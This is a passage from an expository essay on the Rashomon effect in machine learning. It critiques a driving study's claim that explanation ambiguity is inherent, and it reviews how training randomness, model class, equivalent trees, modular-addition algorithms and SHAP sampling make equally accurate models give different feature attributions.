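There is no cross term, because y − m(x) averages zero at every x. The first term on the right is the same for all models. A model can therefore be optimal only if the second term is zero, which means that f equals m except on inputs that have zero probability. The same holds for log loss, the standard loss for predicted probabilities. There the excess is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, and it is zero only if they match. Under either loss, all exactly optimal models are the same function wherever data can fall. (Classification accuracy offers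 no such guarantee, since predicted probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same decision.)

The earlier example shows how there can be several Markov boundaries. One model used only A and the other only B. Both are optimal, and they differ only on combinations that never occur, such as A = 0 with B = 1.

Some explainers nevertheless evaluate models at such combinations. When A and B are both 0, both models predict 0.8, which is 0.25 above the average prediction of 0.55. Interventional SHAP, which evaluates the models at the impossible combinations, credits the whole 0.25 to A in one model and to B in the other. Conditional SHAP, which does not, gives each feature 0.125 in both models. So when A and B are exactly redundant, whether the two models' attributions differ depends on the explainer, even though the models use different features.

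Most of the multiplicity people observe in practice is among models that are only close to optimal. By the formula above, a model's excess squared-error loss is its mean squared distance from m. If the model class is flexible enough to contain m and small variations on it, the Rashomon set has many members for every positive tolerance. In this weak sense, the Rashomon effect is inevitable in every prediction problem, even those with no redundancy or missing variables. The existence of many good models is therefore no evidence that a particular problem is ambiguous, because their explanations must also differ substantially.

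Models with similar predictions can have different explanations. The predictions of any two members of such a set differ by at most 2√ε in root-mean-square terms, but their slopes can be very far apart. Suppose a single feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone adds a small ripple, 0.1 sin(100x), to the best predictor. The excess loss is only about 0.005, but the ripple changes the slope by as much as 10 in either direction, so an explainer based on slopes would give very different results for the two models. If the noise variance is 1, the rippled model is well within a 5% tolerance, although the analyst could exclude it by allowing only smooth functions.

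So finding equally accurate models with different explanations does not by itself show that the ambiguity is inherent. The ambiguity may come from exact redundancy, as in the example with A and B, or from a missing variable that leaves the desired explanation undetermined. In either case, it would persist with unlimited data of the same kind. Otherwise, the argument that it is inherent depends on near-redundancy or noise, together with a tolerance the analyst chose, such as the 5% in the driving study by Spieker and colleagues.

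## The driving study that called the ambiguity inherent

Spieker and colleagues trained two kinds of models to work out why a car acted as it did. Models of the same kind gave different explanations, and the researchers concluded that the ambiguity is "not just a modeling artifact". Whether that follows depends on how they set up the experiment.

### Finding the cause of an action

When a car stops, a model has to use a description of the surrounding traffic to identify the object that made it stop, such as a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Spieker and colleagues assume that each action has a single cause in the scene. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since an action can have several causes or a cause that no sensor recorded.

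The models receive scene graphs instead of video, and each graph covers five frames. Each object is a node, and the edge between two objects records how they relate in each frame. The relations are qualitative. Distance, for example, has four levels from "very close" to "very far", and other relations describe how the objects move and how they are positioned relative to each other. The format comes from *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

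The scenes come from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second videos recorded by cars in real traffic. A second dataset, DriveLM, adds human labels for the objects that mattered to the driver's decision. Together they provided 2,131 scenes with both an action by the recording car and a labelled object. The twelve possible actions combine three directions (straight, left, right) with four speeds (fast, normal, slow, not moving).

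Spieker and colleagues approached the task in two ways.

- *Boosted trees* look at one pair of objects at a time, the recording car and one other object. The model is a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. From the relations between the two objects, it predicts which action the car took. The object whose pair scores highest for the actual action counts as the cause.
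- *Graph neural networks* take in the whole scene and pass information between objects along the edges. They also predict the action, but they do not directly name an object. To find one, the researchers used integrated gradients, an explainer that adds up a model's slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The object with the largest attribution counts as the cause.

In both cases they then used SHAP to rank the chosen object's features by the absolute size of their attributions. The trees used 42 features and the networks used 45.

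The driving study trained 100 tree models and 116 networks, and kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best validation performance for its kind. All 100 tree models passed, since their performance varied by only 2%. Thirty-two of the networks passed. All models used the same split between training and validation data, so models of the same kind differed only because of randomness in training.

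### How much the models agreed

For each scene, the researchers calculated Kendall's W for the models' feature rankings, once for all predictions and once for only those that picked the labelled object.

| Models | Predictions included | Mean W | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | all | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | correct object | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
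| Graph networks | all | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Graph networks | correct object | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The number of models affects W, so mean rank correlations are a safer comparison. With all predictions included, the mean correlation is about 0.31 for the 100 tree models and 0.04 for the 32 networks. Two networks that predict almost equally well therefore produce nearly unrelated rankings.

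The low W for the trees does not rule out close agreement on the most important features, because W gives the order of unimportant features just as much weight. If all 100 tree models ranked the same five features first, in the same order, and put the other 37 in random order, their mean correlation would be 0.32 and W would also be 0.32, the value in the table. Someone who read only the top five features would see perfect agreement. This explanation does not work for the networks. If they had all agreed on just the top feature and ordered the other 44 at random, their mean correlation would have been 0.065, higher than the actual 0.04.

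Spieker and colleagues also compared the top k features, for k from 1 to 20. The trees agreed with one another much more than the networks did, except on the first feature. As k grew, agreement fell among the networks but changed less among the trees. For the most influential features, the researchers report a Fleiss' kappa between 0.6 and 0.9, which they find reassuring.

How reassuring this is depends on how they corrected for chance. Kappa normally takes into account how rarely models call a feature important, so random rankings score about 0 at every k. Spieker and colleagues describe a chance term that follows a uniform distribution, which would treat "important" and "unimportant" as equally likely. In that version, two random rankings of p features have an expected kappa of

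(1 − 2k/p)²

With 42 features, this version of kappa would average 0.91 for random rankings when comparing the top feature, 0.58 for the top five, 0.27 for the top ten and almost 0 for the top 20. It starts high because two models that choose different top features still agree that the other 40 are not first. If the researchers used this version, a kappa between 0.6 and 0.9 is weak evidence of agreement on the first few features, and it is unsurprising that the networks did as well as the trees on the first one. The trees' advantage further down the list would still be real, because random rankings could not keep kappa steady as more features are compared.

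### Agreement on correct predictions

The rows for all predictions mix disagreement about the prediction with disagreement about its explanation. If one model selects a pedestrian as the cause and another selects a parked car, their rankings describe different objects, so we shouldn't expect them to match. Only the rows for correct predictions compare explanations of the same choice, which makes them the most relevant to why equally good models explain the same prediction differently.

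Agreement is higher in these rows. For the networks, W rises from 0.07 to 0.14 and reaches 1.00 in at least one scene. Spieker and colleagues take the 1.00 to mean that the networks sometimes agree perfectly.

A simpler reason may be the number of models, which probably varies from scene to scene because the researchers kept only the predictions that picked the labelled object for these rows. They do not report how many were left in each scene. If only one model was right, W is 1, because a single ranking always agrees with itself. If seven were right and their rankings were unrelated, W would average 0.14.

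The other figures in the table are compatible with this. If only one network was right in 4% of the scenes, and W was 0.10 in the rest, as expected from ten unrelated rankings, the mean would be 0.14 and the standard deviation 0.18, as reported. Many other combinations would also fit, so this shows only that the increase need not reflect better agreement.

The top-k results also point this way. The networks' top-k agreement was lower when they picked the correct object, which surprised the researchers. Kappa is an average over pairs of models, so unlike W, it does not tend to rise when there are fewer models.

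It is plausible that few networks were right, because finding the labelled object is hard. In *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks*, Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network directly on the DriveLM labels. It found 63% of the relevant objects, but only 18% of the objects it flagged were relevant. The networks in the driving study learned from the car's actions, not from those labels.

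For the trees, the increase in W from 0.32 to 0.40 is harder to attribute to having few models per scene. If their mean correlation had stayed at 0.31, W would have reached 0.40 only if about eight of the 100 models were left per scene. Some of the increase probably comes from comparing explanations of the same object.

### Does the conclusion follow?

If the problem causes the ambiguity, disagreement should appear in any suitable model class, and it appeared in both classes tested. The trees provide the better evidence because training stops adding trees once performance levels off, so their disagreement is harder to attribute to excess capacity.

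However, each kind of model also had its own source of randomness. The tree models were trained on random subsets of the examples and features, a standard way to prevent overfitting. When a subset lacks the most useful feature, the model has to use another. Part of the trees' disagreement therefore comes from a training method designed to vary which features they can use.

The gap between 0.31 and 0.04 is also hard to explain by a purely inherent cause. Both kinds of models were fitted to the same actions in the same traffic, so something other than the traffic must account for the gap. But we can't treat the trees' disagreement as the inherent part and the rest as an artifact. The random subsets may exaggerate the trees' disagreement, or it could be too low because tree models may all tend to choose the same one of two equally useful features, which would hide a real ambiguity.

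Strictly speaking, the two approaches solve different prediction problems. A tree model takes one pair of objects as input, while a network takes the whole scene. The trees' training labels are also very noisy, because every pair in a scene is labeled with the car's action, whether or not the object influenced it. The accuracy, precision and recall that Belmecheri and colleagues report in their 2025 paper imply that only about one object in 26 was relevant. If the proportion is similar here, roughly 25 of every 26 training examples pair an object with an action it did not cause.

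Such noise can make even the best model poor, and other models can then match it easily. When Belmecheri and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, they tested boosted trees on five actions. The model recognised between 16% and 43% of the examples of each action, and the researchers blamed noise for the weak results. Spieker and colleagues use different actions and do not say how accurate their best models are, only that the others come close. If the best models are weak, many of those within 5% may have learned little about what makes a car stop or turn. Disagreement among these models would then not show that several good explanations exist.

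The explainer could also contribute to the disagreement, because SHAP values for a neural network are usually estimates that can change from one run to the next. Spieker and colleagues do not report running SHAP twice on the same network, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the explainer. They also explained the action the car took, even when a network had predicted a different one. Two networks in the "correct" rows therefore chose the same object but did not necessarily predict the same action.

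Comparing the trees with the networks would have helped show whether the ambiguity is inherent. Spieker and colleagues say in their abstract that they measured agreement both within and between the two kinds of models, but they report only agreement within each. If the ambiguity lies in the traffic scenes, scenes with low agreement among the trees should also tend to have low agreement among the networks. The trees' agreement varied widely, from a W of 0.08 in one scene to 0.61 in another, so such a pattern could have shown up. Features that substitute for each other in the trees should also do so in the networks, once the researchers match the two feature lists.

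### Two possible causes

Spieker and colleagues suggest two causes themselves, symmetries in the data and overparameterization. Only symmetries would clearly make the ambiguity inherent.

They use "symmetries" to mean that different features or objects may be equally good reasons for an action. A car might stop because of a person on the crosswalk or because of a ball rolling into the street. That example involves two objects, whereas the reported rankings concern the features of one object. Those features can be redundant too, because the graph records the same relations in five successive frames, and a parked car that is far away in one frame will usually be far away in the next. One model could rely on the distance in the fourth frame and another on the distance in the fifth, and their predictions would be almost the same.

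If symmetries cause the ambiguity, some models should rely on one feature where others rely on another, and the same features should be interchangeable across model classes. Removing one of two interchangeable features should leave performance unchanged and make the explanations more alike. Changing the network's size should make little difference, as long as it can still use either feature.

Spieker and colleagues suggest that an overparameterized network, which has more capacity than the task needs, may have many redundant internal pathways for the same function. This redundancy alone cannot explain their results, because SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input have the same SHAP values, however different they are inside. Excess capacity can matter only if the networks' outputs differ on some inputs, such as combinations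 of features that SHAP evaluates but that rarely occur in traffic.

If this is the cause, smaller or more constrained networks should agree more without predicting worse. Disagreement should also be greater in more flexible model classes, and the networks did disagree more than the trees. But this is weak evidence, because the networks and trees differed in so many other ways.

A later experiment involving two of the same researchers shows that explanations can differ even when behaviour is identical. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks from different random starting points to imitate an optimal policy in a simulated environment. The training data contained the right action for every state, so the outcome had no noise and examples were not scarce. They used a program that follows every state a network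 can reach to identify networks that always acted the same way. Some of these networks still ranked the features differently.

Redundant features could have caused that result, but so could the explainer. It measured how much the output changes when a feature changes very slightly, but the features in that environment are whole numbers, so a slight change leads to a state that does not exist. Gross and colleagues also summarise the driving study, and mention the divergent explanations but do not repeat the claim that the ambiguity is inherent.

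When models reach the right answer in different ways, those ways may be equally good, or some of the models may be badly trained. Spieker and colleagues write that they lack the data to tell which is true in their driving study. They also note that the size of the effect may vary with the model family, and that they tested only one kind of tree model and one network architecture.

### The smallest useful experiment

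The study does show that retraining can change an explanation greatly while hardly affecting validation performance. On these traffic scenes, one network's feature ranking barely predicted another's. That is a good reason not to present a single ranking as *the* reason for a prediction, whatever causes the disagreement. To support the claim that the ambiguity is inherent, the researchers would have to vary the problem while keeping the modelling fixed.

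They could do this with the tree models and scenes they already have. They would retrain the 100 models with the same settings and seeds, but give them each relation only from the last of the five frames. Then they would compare the new rankings with the old ones on only the features both versions share. Each comparison should use the same number of models per scene, and only models that picked the labelled object.

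If performance held up and agreement rose, the repeated frames would be a source of the ambiguity, and the claim would be at least partly right. This ambiguity would not be very interesting, though, since the models' explanations would have referred to the same relation at different moments. If performance held up but agreement did not rise, redundancy between frames could not explain the disagreement, and the next step would be to examine the random subsets used in training. If performance fell, the earlier frames must have contained information that the remaining frames lacked, and the researchers would need to remove fewer features.

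## The case that the ambiguity comes from how models are built

A loss function defines what counts as an error, but people or random-number generators must still choose where training starts, the order of the examples, when training stops, and how large the model is. If explanation ambiguity is an artifact, these choices are why equally accurate models give different explanations, as the networks in the driving study did. A better procedure should then make the explanations agree without any new data.

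### How training leads to different functions

The two correlated features from the earlier example are enough to see why the start and end of training matter. Many models, including neural networks, learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The best weights in the example are (1, 0). Let s be the error in the sum of the weights, w₁ + w₂ − 1, and d the error in their difference, w₁ − w₂ − 1. The formula for the excess loss then becomes

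excess loss = ½(1 + r)s² + ½(1 − r)d²

With small steps, s decays at a rate proportional to 1 + r, and d at a rate proportional to 1 − r. At a correlation of 0.95, the first rate is 39 times the second. The model therefore learns the combined weight of the two features much faster than it learns how to divide that weight between them. The table follows two runs until the error in the sum has fallen by 99%.

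| Starting weights | Weights at that point | Excess loss | Feature ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.2) | (0.73, 0.26) | 0.007 | x₁ |
| (−0.2, 0.2) | (0.37, 0.62) | 0.039 | x₂ |

With a noise variance of 1, both models are within the 5% tolerance. The difference in their rankings is purely an artifact of training, which started from different weights and stopped before the data had corrected them. If the second run lasted nearly three times as long, it would also rank x₁ first, and both runs would eventually reach (1, 0).

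If the features are identical, r is 1 and d never shrinks, so the two runs end at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), however long they last. If every run started from zero, all of them would end at (½, ½). The explanations would then agree, but only because of the starting point, since every other division between the features fits the data equally well.

The order of the examples has a similar effect. Each training step usually estimates the best direction from a small batch of examples, so it contains some random error. Where the loss is nearly flat, later steps barely correct these errors, so the final weights depend on the order of the batches. *Dropout*, which switches off random units at each step to prevent overfitting, introduces the same kind of error.

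Excess capacity adds more flat directions, which are changes to the weights that leave every training prediction the same. A linear model has such directions when it has more weights than training examples. Gradient descent never moves the weights in those directions, so part of the random initial weights remains in the finished model. In a neural network, the loss also has many separate low points, and the initial weights influence which one training reaches. Parikh classes these low points as part of the structure of the learning problem because they persist even with unlimited data. Here they count as part of model building because they exist only once someone has chosen a network.

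Too small a model class can also cause ambiguity. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and the two features are independent with equal variance. The best linear model is unique and weights both features equally. If the analyst allows only one feature, the model with x₁ and the model with x₂ are equally accurate, and chance variation in the sample determines which one is selected. In the earlier example, the same restriction made the ranking unambiguous because the smaller class still contained the best model.

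The search method also matters. The usual algorithm for decision trees chooses the best split at each step without looking ahead. According to Parikh, this algorithm rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set of the best sparse trees, so the trees analysts compare may not be good ones.

### Varying one source of randomness at a time

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested three of these causes separately. For each of five datasets, they trained a pool of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights. In a second pool only the order of the examples varied, in a third only the dropout, and in a fourth all three. They did this at each of four batch sizes, for a total of 8,000 networks.

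The table gives the mean test accuracy and its standard deviation for two of the pools, at a batch size of 32.

| Dataset | Input values | Network | Only starting weights vary | Only data order varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 617 | two hidden layers | 86.2 ± 1.6% | 86.4 ± 1.2% |
| Optical Digits | 64 | two hidden layers | 95.4 ± 0.6% | 95.8 ± 0.3% |
| Waveform | 21 | two hidden layers | 84.5 ± 1.3% | 83.2 ± 1.2% |
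| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 784 | ResNet-20 | 93.0 ± 0.2% | 92.9 ± 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (images of objects) | 3,072 | ResNet-20 | 86.7 ± 0.3% | 86.6 ± 0.3% |

The first three datasets are tabular. ResNet-20 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image. From each pool, the researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the pool's best, using ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points.

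They used integrated gradients, as in the driving study, and three other explainers. *Vanilla gradients* takes the slope of the output with respect to each input. *Occlusion* hides part of the input and records how the output changes. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the inputs. None of the four relies on random sampling, as some versions of SHAP do, so noise in the explainer cannot account for the results.

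Apicella and colleagues compared two networks' explanations only when both predicted the same class for the same input. They measured the overlap between the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features in each explanation. On the tabular data, overlap was generally lowest when the networks differed only in starting weights, and it was also low when starting weights, data order and dropout all varied. Explanations agreed more when the networks differed only in data order or only in dropout. This pattern was broadly the same for all four explainers. On the images, overlap varied less between the sources of randomness.

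The prediction problem was the same for every pool built from one dataset, so it cannot explain why some pools agreed more than others. But the pools that varied only data order or dropout all started from one set of weights, and their higher agreement may mean only that networks with the same starting weights end up close together. The Waveform results suggest that starting weights have a lasting effect. The pool with shared starting weights and varying data order was on average 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the pool with different starting weights, and the dropout pool was equally low, probably because the shared weights happened to be a slightly poor starting point.

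Fixing the starting weights therefore makes an explanation more reproducible but gives no reason to prefer it, because other starting weights could produce a different explanation that is just as reproducible.

Larger Rashomon sets did not always contain more varied explanations. On the tabular data, varying the order or dropout usually gave larger sets than varying the starting weights, but the explanations agreed more. On the images, agreement hardly changed as the tolerance rose and more networks qualified. In the two-feature example, by contrast, a higher tolerance allowed a wider range of weights. But that calculation covered every model in the set, while a pool contains only the models that one training procedure reached. The models it did not reach may have very different explanations.

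It is unclear why the sources differed less on images. The experiment used one architecture for all the tabular datasets and another for both image datasets, so it cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the network, as Apicella and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that chance agreement might also be more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. But two random rankings share on average 10% of their top 10%, regardless of the number of inputs, so having more inputs would not raise the average overlap expected by chance.

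### Nearly identical outputs, different explanations

Two networks that predict the same class can still differ in confidence, which might explain some of the disagreement. An earlier study makes this less likely as a general explanation. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same examples in the same order, varying only the starting weights, and kept those within five percentage points of the best accuracy. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the networks' predicted probabilities, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely incompatible ones.

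| Dataset | Networks kept | Mean accuracy | Mean distance between outputs | Top features compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text) | 20 of 20 | 91% | 0.032 | 11 |
| Dry Bean | 99 of 100 | 89% | 0.021 | 4 of 16 |
| Breast Cancer | 100 of 100 | 95% | 0.002 | 8 of 30 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 51 of 100 | 86% | 0.010 | 8 of 34 |

Müller and colleagues applied five explainers, including integrated gradients and a sampling version of SHAP, to pairs of networks with almost the same outputs, using inputs on which both networks agreed. In nearly all cases, the networks' most important features differed widely, and some pairs differed much more than others. The researchers had first increased the number of samples until the explainers gave stable results, so random noise in the explainers is unlikely to be the main reason for the differences.

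The explanations looked more alike when the researchers compared raw attributions from slope-based explainers. On the simpler tabular datasets, the distances between these attributions were small. The small distances may partly reflect scale. These explainers used the slope of the predicted probability, which levels off near 0 and 1, so a very confident network has a small slope for every feature. Two such networks can have almost equal attributions and still rank the features in opposite orders.

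Networks with such similar outputs may get very different explanations because of the inputs the explainers use. The comparison of outputs used real examples, but three of the explainers, including integrated gradients and SHAP, also evaluate the network on inputs with some or all features set to zero. Such inputs may look nothing like the training data. Training then does little to constrain the network's output on them, and that output may depend on the starting weights.

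Müller and colleagues conclude that scientists should be careful about drawing hypotheses about the world from one network's explanations, because many other networks could have led to different hypotheses. They also warn against reusing an explanation after a model update, even if the new model performs just as well.

Unlike these two studies, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares model classes on the same data, and it found the same contrast between trees and networks as the driving study. It counts a pair of features as unstable if their order flips more than 10% of the time across retrained models. Of the 435 possible pairs among 30 features, 380 were unstable in neural networks, but only 162 in boosted trees.

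At least 218 pairs, half of the total, were therefore unstable in the networks but not in the trees. Some of this gap comes from the explainer, which computed SHAP values exactly for the trees but by sampling for the networks. A control with one fixed network suggests this part is small, since differences between networks were about eight times as large as the sampling noise.

Some pairs of features were unstable in both model classes. For example, the order of a perimeter and an area, which carry much of the same information, flipped in 40% of comparisons between networks and 48% of those between tree models. Changing the model class did not help with this pair, which suggests that the instability comes from redundancy in the data. Instability that appeared only among the networks is more likely to be an artifact of model choice.

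### Two trees with the same predictions

Two decision trees can make the same predictions but have different explanations. Suppose a model should answer "yes" only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. One tree can check x₁ first, and another can check x₂ first. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* that the two trees give the same answer for every input, but a common measure of feature importance ranks their features differently.

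That measure, Gini importance, is the reduction in impurity at a feature's splits. The impurity of a group is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" cases. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips. A quarter of all cases are then "yes", and the impurity is 0.375. Checking x₁ first puts half of the cases in a group with no "yes" cases and the other half in an evenly mixed group with an impurity of 0.5. The average impurity falls to 0.25. Checking x₂ next brings it to zero. So x₁ has an importance of 0.125 and x₂ has 0.25. Checking x₂ first would swap these values.

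SHAP depends only on a model's outputs, so it gives both trees the same explanation. When both features are 1, each has a SHAP value of 0.375. The trees' feature importances differ because the same function is written in two ways and the importance measure depends on which one is used.

Different trees often represent the same function. McTavish and colleagues used the TreeFARMS algorithm to find the Rashomon set of sparse trees on four datasets and counted how many different functions the trees represented.

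| Dataset | Trees in the Rashomon set | Different functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 | 17% |
| Coupon | 666 | 55 | 8% |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 1,409 | 20% |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,657 | 19% |

Counting trees instead of functions would, on average, overestimate the number of good models by a factor of about 5 on Wine Quality and 12 on Coupon, with the other two datasets in between. It would also give extra weight to functions that have many equivalent trees.

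McTavish and colleagues remove the duplicates by rewriting every tree as a short list of conditions, any of which is sufficient for a "yes", so that equivalent trees have the same form. However, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) prove in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that the method's running time and memory use grow exponentially in the worst case, and that it can give the wrong answer about whether two trees are equivalent unless certain conditions hold.

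Neural networks also have duplicates, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion such orderings. This ambiguity is entirely an artifact, and comparing functions instead of their written form eliminates it. But duplicates cannot explain disagreement between SHAP values, and removing them on COMPAS still leaves more than 2,000 different functions that perform about equally well.

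### Modular addition

Data on patients or loan applicants contain noise and may lack important variables. Modular addition has neither problem. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, with 59 as the fixed number. There are 3,481 possible pairs, and each has one right answer. Many networks learned to add perfectly, but not all used the same method.

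Earlier research had found networks that use a method now called the *clock* algorithm. A network places every number t on a circle, at the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k, the frequency. It then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

A similar formula gives the sine. The network scores each candidate answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

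The *pizza* algorithm begins with the same circle, but takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies 15° from the vertical, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint between 12 and 1 is at the same angle but close to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or one o'clock, in both cases.

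The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Near-opposite pairs are also difficult to tell apart, because their midpoints are close to the centre. Pizza networks compensate by combining circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are far apart on one circle can be close on another. In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%. Their clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

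The researchers could tell the two kinds apart by their scores. A pizza network scores an answer by

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

so it gives even the right answer a low score on that circle when a and b are nearly opposite. In a clock network, the score of the right answer does not depend on the distance between a and b. The slopes differ too. In the pizza network, the score responded almost identically to changes in the two numbers' positions, with an average similarity of 99.37%. In the clock network it was 33.36%.

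The architecture largely determines which method a network learns. The clock requires multiplication, which a transformer can do through *attention*, where some parts of the input control how much others count. The pizza requires only absolute values, which the network's ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that ranged from uniform attention, which is the same for every input, to full attention. As they increased it, the networks switched quite abruptly from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at higher settings, probably because their ordinary layers were more powerful.

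Many networks used neither method in its pure form. Only about 34% of the perfectly accurate one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and fewer than 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves.

### One algorithm or several?

The random starting weights also help determine which frequencies a network uses. No frequency is better than another here. If we multiply every number by 2 and take remainders after dividing by 59, all the sums stay correct, but a circle with one frequency becomes a circle with a different one. Since 59 is prime, multiplications like this can turn any of the 29 distinct frequencies into any other. This symmetry in the task leaves the choice of frequency open, so something arbitrary has to settle it.

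*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how this happens in a simplified network with small starting weights. Early in training, the units hardly affect one another, and the frequencies within each unit compete. Each frequency starts with a random strength and a random mismatch between its input and output phases, and these values determine which one comes to dominate.

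McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but the theorem guarantees that only one number, 10, does both.

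The units of a network work similarly, but less exactly. A unit with a given frequency responds to a group of possible answers spread around the circle, and units with other frequencies respond to other groups. Only the right answer gets strong support from all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that a few random frequencies are enough for this. By their formula, five frequencies are enough with 59 numbers, and nine with 5,900, to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score.

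They tested the idea on clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks with one to four layers. Replacing first-layer units with simple waves did not reduce accuracy, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the task's size, as they had predicted. Simple waves fitted less well in the deeper layers of transformers, so they had to add a second kind of wave. They also cannot explain why networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers use every frequency, when most others use only a few.

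*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a geometric version of the claim. Two positions on a circle together define a point on a torus (the surface of a ring), and addition maps this point to one on a single circle. According to this hypothesis, all the architectures compute this same map, but through different intermediate steps.

The two accounts could both be right, though the disagreement may remain at a finer level. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general recipe that programmers can implement in different ways. The algorithm can serve as a single explanation of how all the networks add, but someone who wants to change a particular network has to know whether it multiplies coordinates or takes midpoints, and which frequencies it uses.

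SHAP, on the other hand, explains an answer the same way for every network that always adds correctly, whatever its method. Let the output be 1 if the network gives the answer in question and 0 otherwise. One of the two numbers alone reveals nothing about the sum, so the expected output is 1/59 until both are known, and then it is 1. Each number receives half of the increase, about 0.49.

Explanations can therefore be ambiguous even without noise, missing variables or redundant features, at least if they are supposed to describe a network's internal method. The architecture determines whether a network uses the clock or the pizza method, which supports the view that the ambiguity comes from how models are built. But the ambiguity about which frequency a network uses comes from the task. If an explanation only has to state how much each number contributed to the answer, all perfect networks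 have the same explanation.

### Choosing a better model class

Those who consider the ambiguity inherent can reply that randomness in training only determines which good-enough function a run finds. If only one function met the tolerance, every successful run would find it, and all the models would have the same SHAP values. On this account, the ambiguity exists before training begins, and varying the starting weights only makes it visible.

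The reply is correct, but the prediction problem alone does not determine which functions are available. The analyst chooses the tolerance and the model class, and a better class may exclude the rival functions. Limiting the model to one feature did this in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95.

A penalty on large weights can have the same effect, depending on its form. With two identical features, only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. A penalty on the squares of the weights is lowest when the weights are equal, so every run splits the sum the same way. A penalty on their absolute values is the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and everything in between, so it doesn't determine the split. Statisticians often use the absolute-value penalty to get short lists of features, and Parikh notes that it picks arbitrarily among correlated ones.

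Some developers have tried to build consistency into much larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a training method in which every run uses the same library of concepts, definition of a concept's absence, and rule for adding up contributions. Its developers say that this addresses the problem of equally good models with contradictory explanations. The method does ensure that explanations from different runs use the same terms, but the runs still produce different parameters, so two models could assign different contributions to the same concept.

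A restriction also needs a justification beyond the agreement it produces. When two features carry exactly the same information about the outcome, an analyst can make all models agree by allowing only the first, but allowing only the second would also make them agree. A good reason to choose one feature might be that it is cheaper to measure or that an experiment has shown that it causes the outcome. Without such a reason, the models agree because the analyst arbitrarily chose one feature for all of them.

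## The case that the explanation method creates the disagreement

Two explanations of the same loan decision can conflict even if nobody retrains the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe an applicant whom a network rated a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. In one run, SHAP ranked loan size, existing credits and loan duration highest. In another, it ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. The two runs used the same network, applicant and explainer, and differed only in the random samples that SHAP drew to estimate its scores.

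When explanations of the same model's prediction conflict, neither the prediction problem nor the choice of model can be the cause, because both are fixed. On the third view, much of the disagreement among explanations arises this way, after training. It can have two causes. Explainers may estimate different quantities, in which case they can all be right and more computing will not make them agree. Repeated runs may also estimate the same quantity with random error, which more computing reduces.

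### True to the model or true to the data

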